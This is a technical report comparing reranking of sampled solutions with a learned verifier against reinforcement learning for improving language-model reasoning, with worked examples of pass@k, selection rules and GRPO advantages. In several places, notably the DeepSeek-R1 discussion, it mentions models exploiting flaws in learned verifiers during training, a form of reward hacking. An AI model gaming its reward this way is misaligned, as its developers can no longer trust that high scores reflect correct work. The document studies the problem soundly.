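# Reranking with a reward model versus reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning

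## Two ways to use a model that judges solutions

When a large language model writes out step-by-step solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming, it often gets a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Developers can therefore train a second model, a verifier, to estimate how likely a written solution is to be correct. They can use it for reranking, also known as best-of-n, in which they sample several solutions to a question and return the one with the highest score. They can also use the scores as a reward for training the first model further, a form of reinforcement learning (RL) that makes high-scoring solutions more likely. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the learned verifier as a tool for reranking. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman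 and colleagues (2022) used verifiers in both ways on the same set of problems.

### How a language model writes a solution

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the question and everything written so far. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, so it always produces the same text for a given question. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how often less likely tokens are chosen.

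Repeated samples differ because of these draws, and an early difference can decide the outcome. One unlucky token may set up the wrong equation, and everything after it builds on that mistake. The best amount of variety depends on how many tries the model gets. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single try and at 0.8 with a hundred, since only one of the hundred needs to work.

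Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate written solutions by raising the probability of each token in a solution supplied by a person or another model. This changes both how often the model is right and how varied its samples are. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school math problems with worked solutions. Over 100 passes through the data, the accuracy of a single answer kept rising, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 100 tries peaked within the first few passes and then dropped. So even without RL, the model that was best at answering once was not the best one to sample 100 times. Cobbe and colleagues therefore stopped after two passes when they planned to rank the model's samples with a verifier.

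### Verifiers and final-answer checks

A verifier is usually a language model adapted to output a score instead of a solution. To train theirs, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by whether it reached the known final answer. A verifier trained on such labels is called an outcome verifier, or outcome-supervised reward model (ORM). The labels are easy to produce but slightly inaccurate, because some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

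A process verifier (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 sampled solutions. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and every later one as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels. Both of their verifiers could score a solution after each step, but they differed in the labels used to train them. Step labels cost far more, but they can help reduce trace error, which is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. This matters to a student reading a worked solution, who needs the steps to be right as well as the answer.

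In this report, "reward model" and "verifier" mean the same thing. Uesato and colleagues also treat them as synonyms. Writers mostly say "reward model" when they have training in mind and "verifier" when they have reranking in mind. Other papers use both terms more loosely. Many reward models predict which of two responses people will prefer, which may have little to do with correctness. Some authors call anything that selects an answer a "verifier". Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, includes unit tests and majority votes. When comparing two papers, it helps to check which kind of verifier each one used.

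A final-answer check is a program that compares an answer with a known reference, or runs code against tests, without using a learned model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, the reasoning model had to put its final answer to a math problem in a box so that a simple rule could compare it with the reference.

### Reranking and reinforcement learning

Reranking does not change the model's weights. For each question, the system samples n solutions, the verifier scores all of them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues used n = 100. The procedure needs only sampled text and scores, so it also works on a model that a developer can access only through a company's interface. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) makes this point about this whole family of methods. Every question requires n solutions and n verifier scores, no matter how many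 questions the system has already answered.

In RL, the developer samples solutions to a set of training problems, scores them, and updates the model's weights to make high-reward solutions more likely. In the simplest version, expert iteration, the developer samples many solutions, fine-tunes the model on the best ones, and repeats. Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds of this. Other algorithms use the rewards directly, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Training takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once, and afterwards the model can answer each question with one sample and no verifier.

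*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* treats reranking and reinforcement learning as two ways to approximate the same target, which is the model's original distribution over solutions, reweighted towards those that score well. Reranking approximates this target afresh for each question, while reinforcement learning stores the approximation in the model's weights. If this is roughly right, the gains should overlap, and a large gain from one method should leave less for the other.

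### One problem, solved on 30% of tries

Suppose a model solves a math problem on 30% of its sampled tries. Its pass@1, the chance that one sample is correct, is 0.3. Its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct, is 1 − 0.7^k, which is 76% for four samples and 97% for ten. The average of pass@k over a set of problems is the coverage, or the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the samples.

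Reranking accuracy cannot exceed coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of a system in which an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best of k samples. A real verifier does worse. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the chance that a correct candidate exists multiplied by the chance that the verifier selects a correct candidate when there is one.

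Reranking can help less when a model's 30% success rate is an average over a benchmark than when it is 30% on every problem. If a model always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven, its pass@1 is 30% and so is its coverage at any k, so reranking can't improve its score. Real models fall between these two cases. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from MATH, a benchmark harder than GSM8K, on 27% of tries on average. If all the problems had been equally hard for the model, its coverage at ten tries would have been 96%. The actual per-problem rates gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

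Majority voting, or self-consistency, samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer, without using a verifier. It can succeed on the 30% problem even though most samples are wrong. If the other 70% are spread over seven wrong answers at 10% each, voting becomes more likely to return the correct answer as the number of samples grows. But if 40% of samples give the same wrong answer, taking more samples makes voting more likely to return that answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, conjectured that correct solutions agree with each other more than wrong ones do. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. A verifier is worth adding only if it improves on majority voting.

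For the problem that the model solves in 30% of random samples, greedy decoding produces a single answer, and the 30% figure does not determine whether that answer is right. "Accuracy with one answer" can therefore mean either the accuracy of the greedy answer or the average accuracy of random samples, and it is unsound to compare one method's greedy accuracy with another's sampling average.

KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model's distribution of outputs. It is the average, over outputs of the new model, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. Suppose RL raises the success rate on the example from 30% to 60%. The smallest possible divergence for that change is

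0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.19,

and a model that always solved the problem would need at least ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20. Actual training tends to move further, since it also shifts wording, length and other things unrelated to correctness. Reranking moves the distribution of returned answers too, by an amount that depends on n, though the weights stay put. The distance matters because a verifier learns from a particular model's solutions, and its scores deserve less trust on solutions unlike those.

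### Three questions that look like one

The question "Does RL beat reranking?" can mean at least three things, which an example with invented inputs can separate. For the 30% problem, a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and the system generates ten solutions and returns a random accepted one. RL raises the single-sample success rate to 60%. Iyengar's formula for this kind of selection gives the values in the right-hand column.

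| | One sample | Ten samples, reranked |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 78% |
| After RL | 60% | 93% |

Reinforcement learning gives the better single answer, at 60% against 30% for reranking (left-hand column). With only one sample there is nothing to rank, so any improvement has to come from training.

With ten samples and reranking, the untrained model scores 78%, which beats the trained model answering once. This comparison is fair for someone choosing between two products, but it gives the untrained model ten times as many samples. A researcher who wants to know what RL did to the model should give the trained model ten samples too.

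RL and reranking together add less than the sum of their separate gains. RL alone adds 30 points and reranking alone adds 48, but together they add 63. Once reranking is in place, RL adds 15 points, half of what it adds alone. The same training run could therefore appear in one paper as a rise from 30% to 60%, measured without reranking, and in another as a rise from 78% to 93%, measured with it.

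The table's figure for the combination is optimistic because it assumes that the ten samples stay independent and that the verifier's error rates stay fixed. RL can break both assumptions by making samples more alike and by favouring solutions that the verifier wrongly accepts. The value in the bottom right-hand cell therefore has to be measured, and careful studies report results with and without help at test time. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) does so on hard math problems, with a verifier that writes feedback for the model to act on instead of ranking finished answers. This feedback still helped a model on which ordinary RL had stopped producing gains, raising the share of problems it solved from 23.7% at the first attempt to 30.4% after 20 rounds.

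### Why final-answer checks do not settle the matter

During training, a learned verifier is often unnecessary because developers can choose problems with reference answers or tests, which let a short program tell right answers from wrong ones. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using only rules to reward the model's reasoning, because models had exploited flaws in learned verifiers during large-scale RL. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever they could validate an answer and a learned reward model elsewhere.

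New questions usually come without a reference answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of code completion, where the user supplies a prompt but no unit tests. But a proof checker such as Lean can check any formal proof, and some software projects come with tests that a fix must pass. When solutions can be checked this way, higher coverage means more problems solved. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised the share of real software issues that one model solved from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250.

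Without a check, much of that gain can be lost. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples on MATH problems from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest improvement from voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Newer verifiers can come much closer to coverage, at least with few samples. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) used five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. At least one attempt succeeded on 86 tasks, and their verifier, which runs its own tests on each attempt, ranked a successful one first or tied for first on 80.

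A learned verifier, in a sense, extends final-answer checks to questions that have none. Cobbe and colleagues used a final-answer check to label their training data, and the verifier then scored solutions to problems whose answers it had never seen. The learned verifier is far less reliable than the check, which complicates many published comparisons. Comparing RL that uses a final-answer check with reranking that uses a learned verifier changes both the method and the judge. To isolate the effect of the method, an experiment has to give both sides the same verifier.

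## Reranking step by step: sampling, scoring and choosing

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier on labelled samples for grade-school math, then used it to choose among new samples for each test question. Most rerankers still follow this procedure.

### From samples to a trained verifier

The training samples should come from the model whose answers the verifier will later rank, because another model may make different mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues sampled roughly 750,000 solutions to about 7,500 training problems from their generator, a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, at a temperature of 0.7, and labelled each solution by checking its final answer. *V-STaR* (2024) represents this kind of data as triples (x, y, z), where x is a problem, y is a sampled solution, and z is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

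The verifier started as a copy of the generator, with an extra output for the score V(x, y). Training minimised the squared error (V(x, y) − z)², so the ideal score is the probability that a solution like this one is correct. The verifier made a prediction after every token. This was harder to learn than a single prediction at the end, but it gave better results and less overfitting.

The verifier did not help when there were too few training problems. The OpenAI team suggested that verifiers trained on so few problems memorise the final answers in the training set. Some later recipes, such as *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), also discard problems on which the samples are all right or all wrong. A verifier could predict those labels from the problem alone.

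A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered each question once. Cobbe and colleagues equated the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size, though it required generating and scoring 100 answers per question. OpenAI reported that its system scored 55% on a set of problems where a small sample of 9- to 12-year-olds scored 60%.

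A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the work. If so, enlarging the verifier would add little, while a bigger generator would give it more correct solutions to choose from.

### Rules for choosing a solution

The simplest rule returns the solution with the highest score:

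ŷ = argmax over i of V(x, yᵢ)

Score-weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer, and returns the answer with the largest total:

â = argmax over a of Σ V(x, yᵢ), summed over the solutions whose answer is a

If all scores are equal, weighted voting reduces to majority voting. The rules can disagree. Suppose eight samples give the answer 12 four times, with scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. They give 15 three times, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and 18 once, with a score of 0.9. Majority voting returns 12, picking the highest-scoring sample returns 18, and weighted voting returns 15, whose scores add up to 1.6.

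The highest-score rule works for programs and proofs, where two correct outputs rarely match, and it can find a correct answer that appears only once. But it fails if even one wrong solution scores above the correct ones. Weighted voting is less sensitive to a single bad score, but it needs answers that a program can compare, and a wrong answer can still win if enough samples share it. Cobbe and colleagues also tried a compromise, a plain majority vote among the top-ranked solutions. This worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100 samples, and with the top 30 out of 3,200.

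A process verifier scores each of a solution's T steps, and the scores s₁, …, s_T must then be combined into one number. Taking the minimum, min(s₁, …, s_T), fits the idea that one wrong step ruins a solution. The product is the natural choice if each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, but it penalises length. Twenty steps at 0.97 multiply to 0.54, while three steps at 0.85 multiply to 0.61, so the shorter solution ranks higher by product but lower by minimum.

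Which rule works best depends on what the step scores mean. Some process verifiers learn from automatic labels, which estimate how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step. Each estimate already reflects every earlier step, so multiplying the estimates counts the same uncertainty several times. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that for these verifiers the last step's score clearly beat both the product and the minimum. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last score did well with automatic labels, such as Math-Shepherd's, and poorly with human ones. It also found that the minimum worked well for picking a single solution and the product for weighted voting. In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), which also used automatic labels, even the highest step score beat the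 minimum.

Voting can be combined with any of these rules. *SCAN* (2025) weighted each solution's vote by its lowest step score, which was more accurate than returning the solution whose lowest step score was highest. Since all the rules use the same scores, a developer can compare them on held-out problems with almost no extra computation.

### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

A generative verifier writes a critique of the solution and then a verdict. Its score is usually the probability it assigns to the word "True" at the end. Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter verifier checks a solution once forwards from the premises and once backwards from the answer, and can run Python code during the check.

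The specially trained model reached 79.0% accuracy when choosing among 128 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The best process verifier in the comparison reached 70.2%, and a 70-billion-parameter outcome reward model reached 55.4%. The outcome model is a weak baseline because the outcome models in this comparison were general reward models built from preference rankings. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning model without the special training is a better baseline, and it reached 72.4%. On GSM8K, the process verifier scored higher than the specially trained model, at 95.4% against 93.3%.

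Some current verifiers involve no training at all. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, asked a general-purpose model to grade solutions on a 20-level scale. A conventional judge reports the most likely grade. They took the average of all the grades, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each:

score = Σ p(g) · value(g), summed over the grades g

Coarse grades often tie. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the conventional judge tied in 26.7% of comparisons. For one pair of attempts, a judge with a five-point scale tied in 88 of 100 repeats and favoured the correct attempt in the other 12. The weighted average with 20 levels never tied, but it favoured the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times, so breaking the ties also introduced errors. Kwok and colleagues reduced such errors by averaging repeated gradings and by grading separate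 criteria.

Sun and colleagues examined 180 scores from this method and found 139 of them between 0.45 and 0.55. Reranking uses only the order of the scores, so a narrow range does not necessarily hurt, but it means a small amount of noise can reverse the order of two candidates.

### Comparing candidates directly

A model that grades solutions one at a time can't compare them with each other. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding problem on which only 4 of 16 candidates were correct, yet the model gave full marks to 12. The researchers instead had the same model rate two candidates side by side. Comparing all pairs of 16 candidates takes 120 calls, so they ran a tournament of at most 48 calls, which mostly paired candidates with similar results so far. On the CodeContests benchmark, this raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 66.1% with separate grading to 73.3%.

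Generative selection puts all the candidates into one prompt. The model reads the problem and a numbered list of solutions, reasons about them, and outputs the number of the best one. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) asked whether a small model could learn to do this. For the math version, they took 37,000 problems that Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, solved on fewer than half of its tries. Each prompt contained a problem and 2 to 16 of the model's solutions, of which at least one and at most half were correct. They then trained another copy of Qwen3-1.7B with RL, rewarding it for choosing a correct solution. This training improved the selector and left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged.

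Before training, the small selector was barely better than a single sample, scoring 38.3% against 37.9% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The table gives results after training, in percent, for solutions from three Qwen3 models on AIME and a harder competition, HMMT.

| Solutions from | Benchmark | One sample | Majority of 8 | Trained selector | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 60.0 |
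| Qwen3-1.7B | HMMT 2025 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 36.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 61.7 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | HMMT 2025 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 55.4 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 69.2 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2025 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 56.7 |

Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The selector's lead over majority voting on AIME is less than one problem. Its lead on HMMT is more convincing, at 5 to 11 points, and with solutions from the 8B model it found nearly every correct answer available. The selector had trained only on solutions from the 1.7B model, so what it learned transferred to stronger models, at least within one model family.

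The gains were smaller on code. A selector trained on code raised accuracy on the LiveCodeBench benchmark from 33.5% to 36.8%, with a ceiling of 45.6%. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the smaller gains partly to noisier labels from unit tests, which pass some faulty programs.

The weakness of untrained small selectors affects other comparisons too. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) presents a verifier that scores 16 candidates jointly in 0.006 seconds, compared with 130 seconds for generative selection. It also reports higher accuracy on AIME problems, 46.2% against 35.6%. But the generative selector was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was prompted to select answers, not trained to, so the accuracy gap may not carry over to trained selectors.

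### Coverage and selection

A reranker's accuracy is coverage, the chance that at least one sampled solution is correct, multiplied by selection accuracy, the chance that the verifier picks a correct solution when there is one. More samples raise coverage but can make selection harder.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, coverage with n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With n = 8, coverage is 94% for p = 0.3 but only 7.7% for p = 0.01. The next table averages over a test set split equally into easy, medium and hard problems.

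| Chance per sample | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium, 30% | 30% | 94% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Hard, 1% | 1% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| Average | 40% | 67% | 72% | 82% |

The first seven extra samples add 27 points, and the next eight add only 4. By then few medium problems are left to solve, so the rest of the gain has to come from hard problems, which need dozens of samples each.

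Selection is also hardest on those problems, since one correct solution may be among 63 wrong ones. Iyengar shows that with few samples, a reranker performs almost as if its verifier never accepted a wrong solution, but with many, its accuracy stops improving. The verifier in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. With that verifier and the same selection rule, accuracy on a problem with p = 0.01 levels off at 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, even as coverage approaches 100%.

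Testing only on problems with at least one correct and one incorrect sample helps isolate the effect of selection, because every selector gets the same result on the others. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) does this for Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with 32 samples per problem. Its verifier chose incorrectly 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for majority voting. The paper also reports separate results for problems where correct solutions are in the minority, where a verifier can help most.

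### Estimating pass@k

The true p of a problem is unknown, so coverage has to come from samples. Drawing k samples and noting whether any is correct gives a very noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew n samples with n larger than k, 200 in their case, and counted the c correct ones. For each problem they computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one.

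With 10 samples, 3 of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Putting the observed success rate of 30% into the coverage formula instead gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. For k above 1, this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. For example, when 1 of 10 samples is correct, the shortcut gives a pass@10 of 65%, even though the ten samples include a correct one.

For large n, the binomial coefficients become too big for ordinary computer arithmetic. *HLS-Eval* (2025) prints the standard code, which instead computes 1 − Π (1 − k/i), with i running from n − c + 1 to n, and returns 1 if fewer than k samples are wrong. The estimator needs at least k samples per problem, so 64 samples cannot give pass@100.

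### What to compare a reranker with

A reranker's accuracy means little unless it is compared, on the same samples, with the average accuracy of a single sample, majority voting and a perfect selector. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) makes this comparison for 1,837 multiple-choice questions about videos, with eight answers to each from Qwen3.5-27B. A single sample was right 55.6% of the time on average, majority voting 58.9%, the best verifier 62.0% and a perfect selector 78.8%. The best verifier therefore gained 6.4 points over a single sample, but only 3.1 over majority voting, which uses no verifier. Four weaker verifiers did worse than majority voting.

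When questions have few possible answers, a perfect selector's accuracy can overstate what reranking could achieve. The questions here had six options, so eight random guesses would include the right one 77% of the time. Much of the perfect selector's 78.8% may therefore come from lucky guesses that no verifier could turn into accuracy. This is much less of a problem for math questions with open-ended numerical answers.

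When the verifier is itself a strong model, reported results should include its accuracy when it answers without seeing the candidates. On another video benchmark, TempCompass, *Selecting or Solving?* found that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 beat majority voting by almost 8 points as a verifier, but scored about 1 point higher still when it answered the questions itself. In that case, someone choosing a system should have the stronger model answer directly.

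Majority voting does not work for programs or long agent tasks, since two correct outputs rarely match. For code, one substitute that needs little computation is to return the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model itself. With 100 samples, this raised the accuracy of one of Chen and colleagues' models from 37.7% to 44.5%, while a perfect selector, which picks a correct sample whenever there is one, would have reached 77.5%. On Terminal-Bench, with five attempts per task, Kwok and colleagues report 83.1% for a single sample and 92.1% for a perfect selector. Their verifier reached 86.5%, which closes a little over a third of that gap.

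### When the verifier is sound and reranking still fails

When reranking gives a poor result, the first thing to check is whether the verifier ranks solutions well. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, record the positions of the lowest-ranked correct solution and the highest-ranked wrong one. If both look good on problems that have correct and wrong candidates, but accuracy still barely improves, the candidates are the cause.

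Sometimes none of the sampled candidates is correct, and no selector can fix that. Low pass@n on held-out problems with known answers reveals this problem. Drawing more samples helps if p, the probability that a single sample is correct, is small but not negligible. Otherwise, the generator has to improve, or the system has to produce new candidates another way. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) uses the verifier's assessments to produce new candidates instead of only ranking existing ones.

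When candidates are nearly identical, pass@n is barely above pass@1 and each problem gets only one or two distinct answers. Common causes are a low temperature and too many passes of fine-tuning. Drawing candidates from several models can also help. Kwok and colleagues took one attempt from each of three models on every issue in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The models solved 76.1% of issues on average, and 84.4% of issues were solved by at least one model. The attempts chosen by the verifier solved 78.2%.

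Finally, a verifier may fail to beat majority voting because the vote already leaves little room for improvement. On the video benchmark VRBench, majority voting was right 91.0% of the time, and using Muse Spark 1.1 as the verifier lowered this to 87.8%. When the vote makes so few errors, a verifier has more chances to replace a right answer than a wrong one.

A verifier is most useful on problems where a wrong answer is more common than the right one. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that majority voting over n samples solves such a problem with probability below e^(−n(√q − √p)²), where p is the probability of the right answer and q that of the more common wrong one. For p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, the bound is 49% at 100 samples and less than 0.1% at 1,000. On a test set with few such problems, even an excellent verifier will barely beat majority voting.

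## Reinforcement learning against a verifier step by step

A developer can make some of the gain from reranking permanent by fine-tuning the generator on the solutions that a reranker would have picked.

### Expert iteration

In one round of expert iteration, the developer samples n solutions to each training problem, scores them with the verifier, keeps the highest-scoring one for each problem, and fine-tunes the model on those. The fine-tuned model then produces the samples for the next round. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) points out that the sampling and scoring are the same as in best-of-n, so expert iteration adds only the fine-tuning.

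When solutions are scored only by whether the final answer is correct, all correct solutions tie, so the developer can keep every one. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a round like this midway through the training pipeline. The developers sampled several solutions per prompt from a partly trained version of the model and kept the correct, readable ones, which gave them about 600,000 examples for fine-tuning.

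One round in effect trains the model to imitate its own reranked output, so the model becomes only as good as best-of-n applied to the starting model, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* notes. On the problem with a 30% success rate, a model that perfectly imitated best-of-4 with a perfect verifier would be right on 76% of single tries.

The second round takes the best of four samples from the new model, each already as good as the best of four from the original. Its target is therefore best-of-16 from the original model, or 1 − 0.7¹⁶ = 99.7%. Five perfect rounds of four samples would match best-of-1,024. In this sense, reranking and RL do the same selection at different times, and the developer decides how much of it to train into the weights and how much to do when a question arrives.

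Real training falls short of this because the model imitates the selected samples imperfectly, especially on new problems, and learns nothing from a training problem with no correct samples. Repeated selection also compounds the verifier's mistakes. If one sample in a thousand is a wrong solution that the verifier scores above everything else, best-of-4 will rarely return it, but after five rounds of selection with perfect imitation, it would be a common answer.

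*BOND* (2024) trains a model so that the distribution of its single samples matches that of best-of-n outputs. Its iterative version repeats this from a starting point that is updated during training. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) instead assumes that the system will still rerank n samples for each question, and trains the model to make the selected sample as good as possible. Every update then needs n samples, which takes a lot of compute when n is large, so the method approximates the reranked output with a BOND-style model, which takes less.

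### From PPO to GRPO

Policy-gradient methods also learn from the solutions that expert iteration discards. They give each sampled solution an advantage, which is its reward minus the reward expected on that problem. The update multiplies the advantage by the gradient of each token's log-probability, so tokens in better-than-expected solutions become more likely and tokens in worse-than-expected ones less likely. Expert iteration corresponds to replacing the advantage with 1 for the solutions it keeps and 0 for the rest.

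The methods differ in how they estimate the expected reward. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from a partial solution. The value model is usually about as large as the generator, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeek-R1* also argues that such predictions are especially hard for long reasoning, where the generator may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. In a test on MATH, PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common default setting of λ, a parameter that controls how the advantages use the value model's predictions. After tuning λ, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO.

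GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs no value model. It samples a group of G solutions to the same problem and uses their average reward as the expected reward. The advantage of solution i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

and every token in the solution gets the same advantage. Training then maximises

min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β · KL(current model ‖ reference model),

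with the first term averaged over the tokens of each solution and then over the group. Here ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced the sample. The ratio starts at 1 and changes if the developer takes several update steps on the same samples. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a good token's probability beyond 1 + ε times its old value, or to cut a bad one's below 1 − ε times. The last term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the starting model, and β sets its strength.

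### One group worked by hand

Suppose the model samples eight solutions to a problem and three reach the right answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each correct solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.

The update raises the probability of every token in the three correct solutions and lowers that of every token in the five wrong ones. It does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within a solution. An algebra mistake that happens to cancel out in a correct solution also gets +1.29. If a wrong solution goes wrong only in its last line, the correct steps before it still get −0.77.

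Useful steps are still reinforced on average, because they appear more often in correct solutions. Ignoring differences in length, an opening shared by all eight solutions gets no net push, because the advantages sum to zero. An opening shared by the three correct solutions and one wrong one gets a net push of 3 × 1.29 − 0.77 = +3.10.

The rarer outcome in a group gets an advantage that is larger in magnitude. If only one solution in eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and the wrong ones get −0.38 each. If seven are correct, they get +0.38 each and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

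When the reward comes from a learned verifier, dividing by the standard deviation can make small, meaningless differences in score drive training as hard as real differences in correctness. Suppose all eight solutions are wrong, and the verifier gives seven of them 0.10 and the eighth 0.12. The eighth then gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct solution would. A final-answer check would have given all eight a reward of 0 and caused no update.

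### Setting up the reward

A developer can give a reward once, at the end of a solution, or after each step. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a reward for the final answer is hard to game if the check is sound, but doesn't show which steps helped, while a process verifier scores individual steps but can be biased and exploitable.

Adding up step scores can reward padding. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) writes the objective for step-level rewards as such a sum. If scores cannot be negative, ten steps at 0.8 total 8, while four perfect steps total only 4. One way to avoid this is to reward each step for how much it changes the estimated chance of success. These changes add up to the final estimate minus the initial one, however many steps there are.

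As Pan and colleagues point out, a fixed verifier has to extrapolate more and more as training changes the model's solutions. The remedy is to sample solutions from the current model, label them and retrain the verifier. But labels are easy to get mainly where final answers can be checked, and there the developer can use the check itself as the reward. When a problem requires a learned verifier, experts usually have to label the new solutions.

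The penalty's strength, β, determines how far a given reward can move the model. For a reward of 0 or 1, maximising the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence multiplies the odds of a correct solution by e^(1/β). With β = 0.5, a success rate of 30% becomes 76%, the same as best-of-4 with a perfect verifier. DeepSeek-R1's training used β = 0.001, at which the penalty would hardly limit the success rate. This comparison is approximate because GRPO rescales rewards. The training also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift from its starting point but did not limit the total distance.

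*AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) both dropped the penalty to encourage exploration. This is easier to justify with a final-answer check, which stays valid however far the model moves, than with a learned verifier, which does not. The penalty also helps preserve variety, because the reward alone scores a model that repeats one correct solution as highly as one that produces ten different ones.

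### Why developers use final-answer checks where they can

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that process verifiers were good at reranking a model's top answers, but that their benefit in large-scale RL was small compared with the extra computation. The paper gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, automatic step labels may be poor, and human labeling does not scale. Third, models learn to exploit the verifier, which then needs retraining. This is the developers' own account of early attempts, and it includes no numbers. The paper says these attempts do not prove the approach unworkable.

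The difference is plausible because the verifier scores far more solutions in RL than in reranking. A reranker may choose among 64 samples from a fixed model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by RL alone, took 10,400 steps with 512 samples each, or about 5.3 million scored solutions, and each step shifted the model towards solutions that had scored well. An error that a reranker would almost never encounter can therefore spread quickly during RL.

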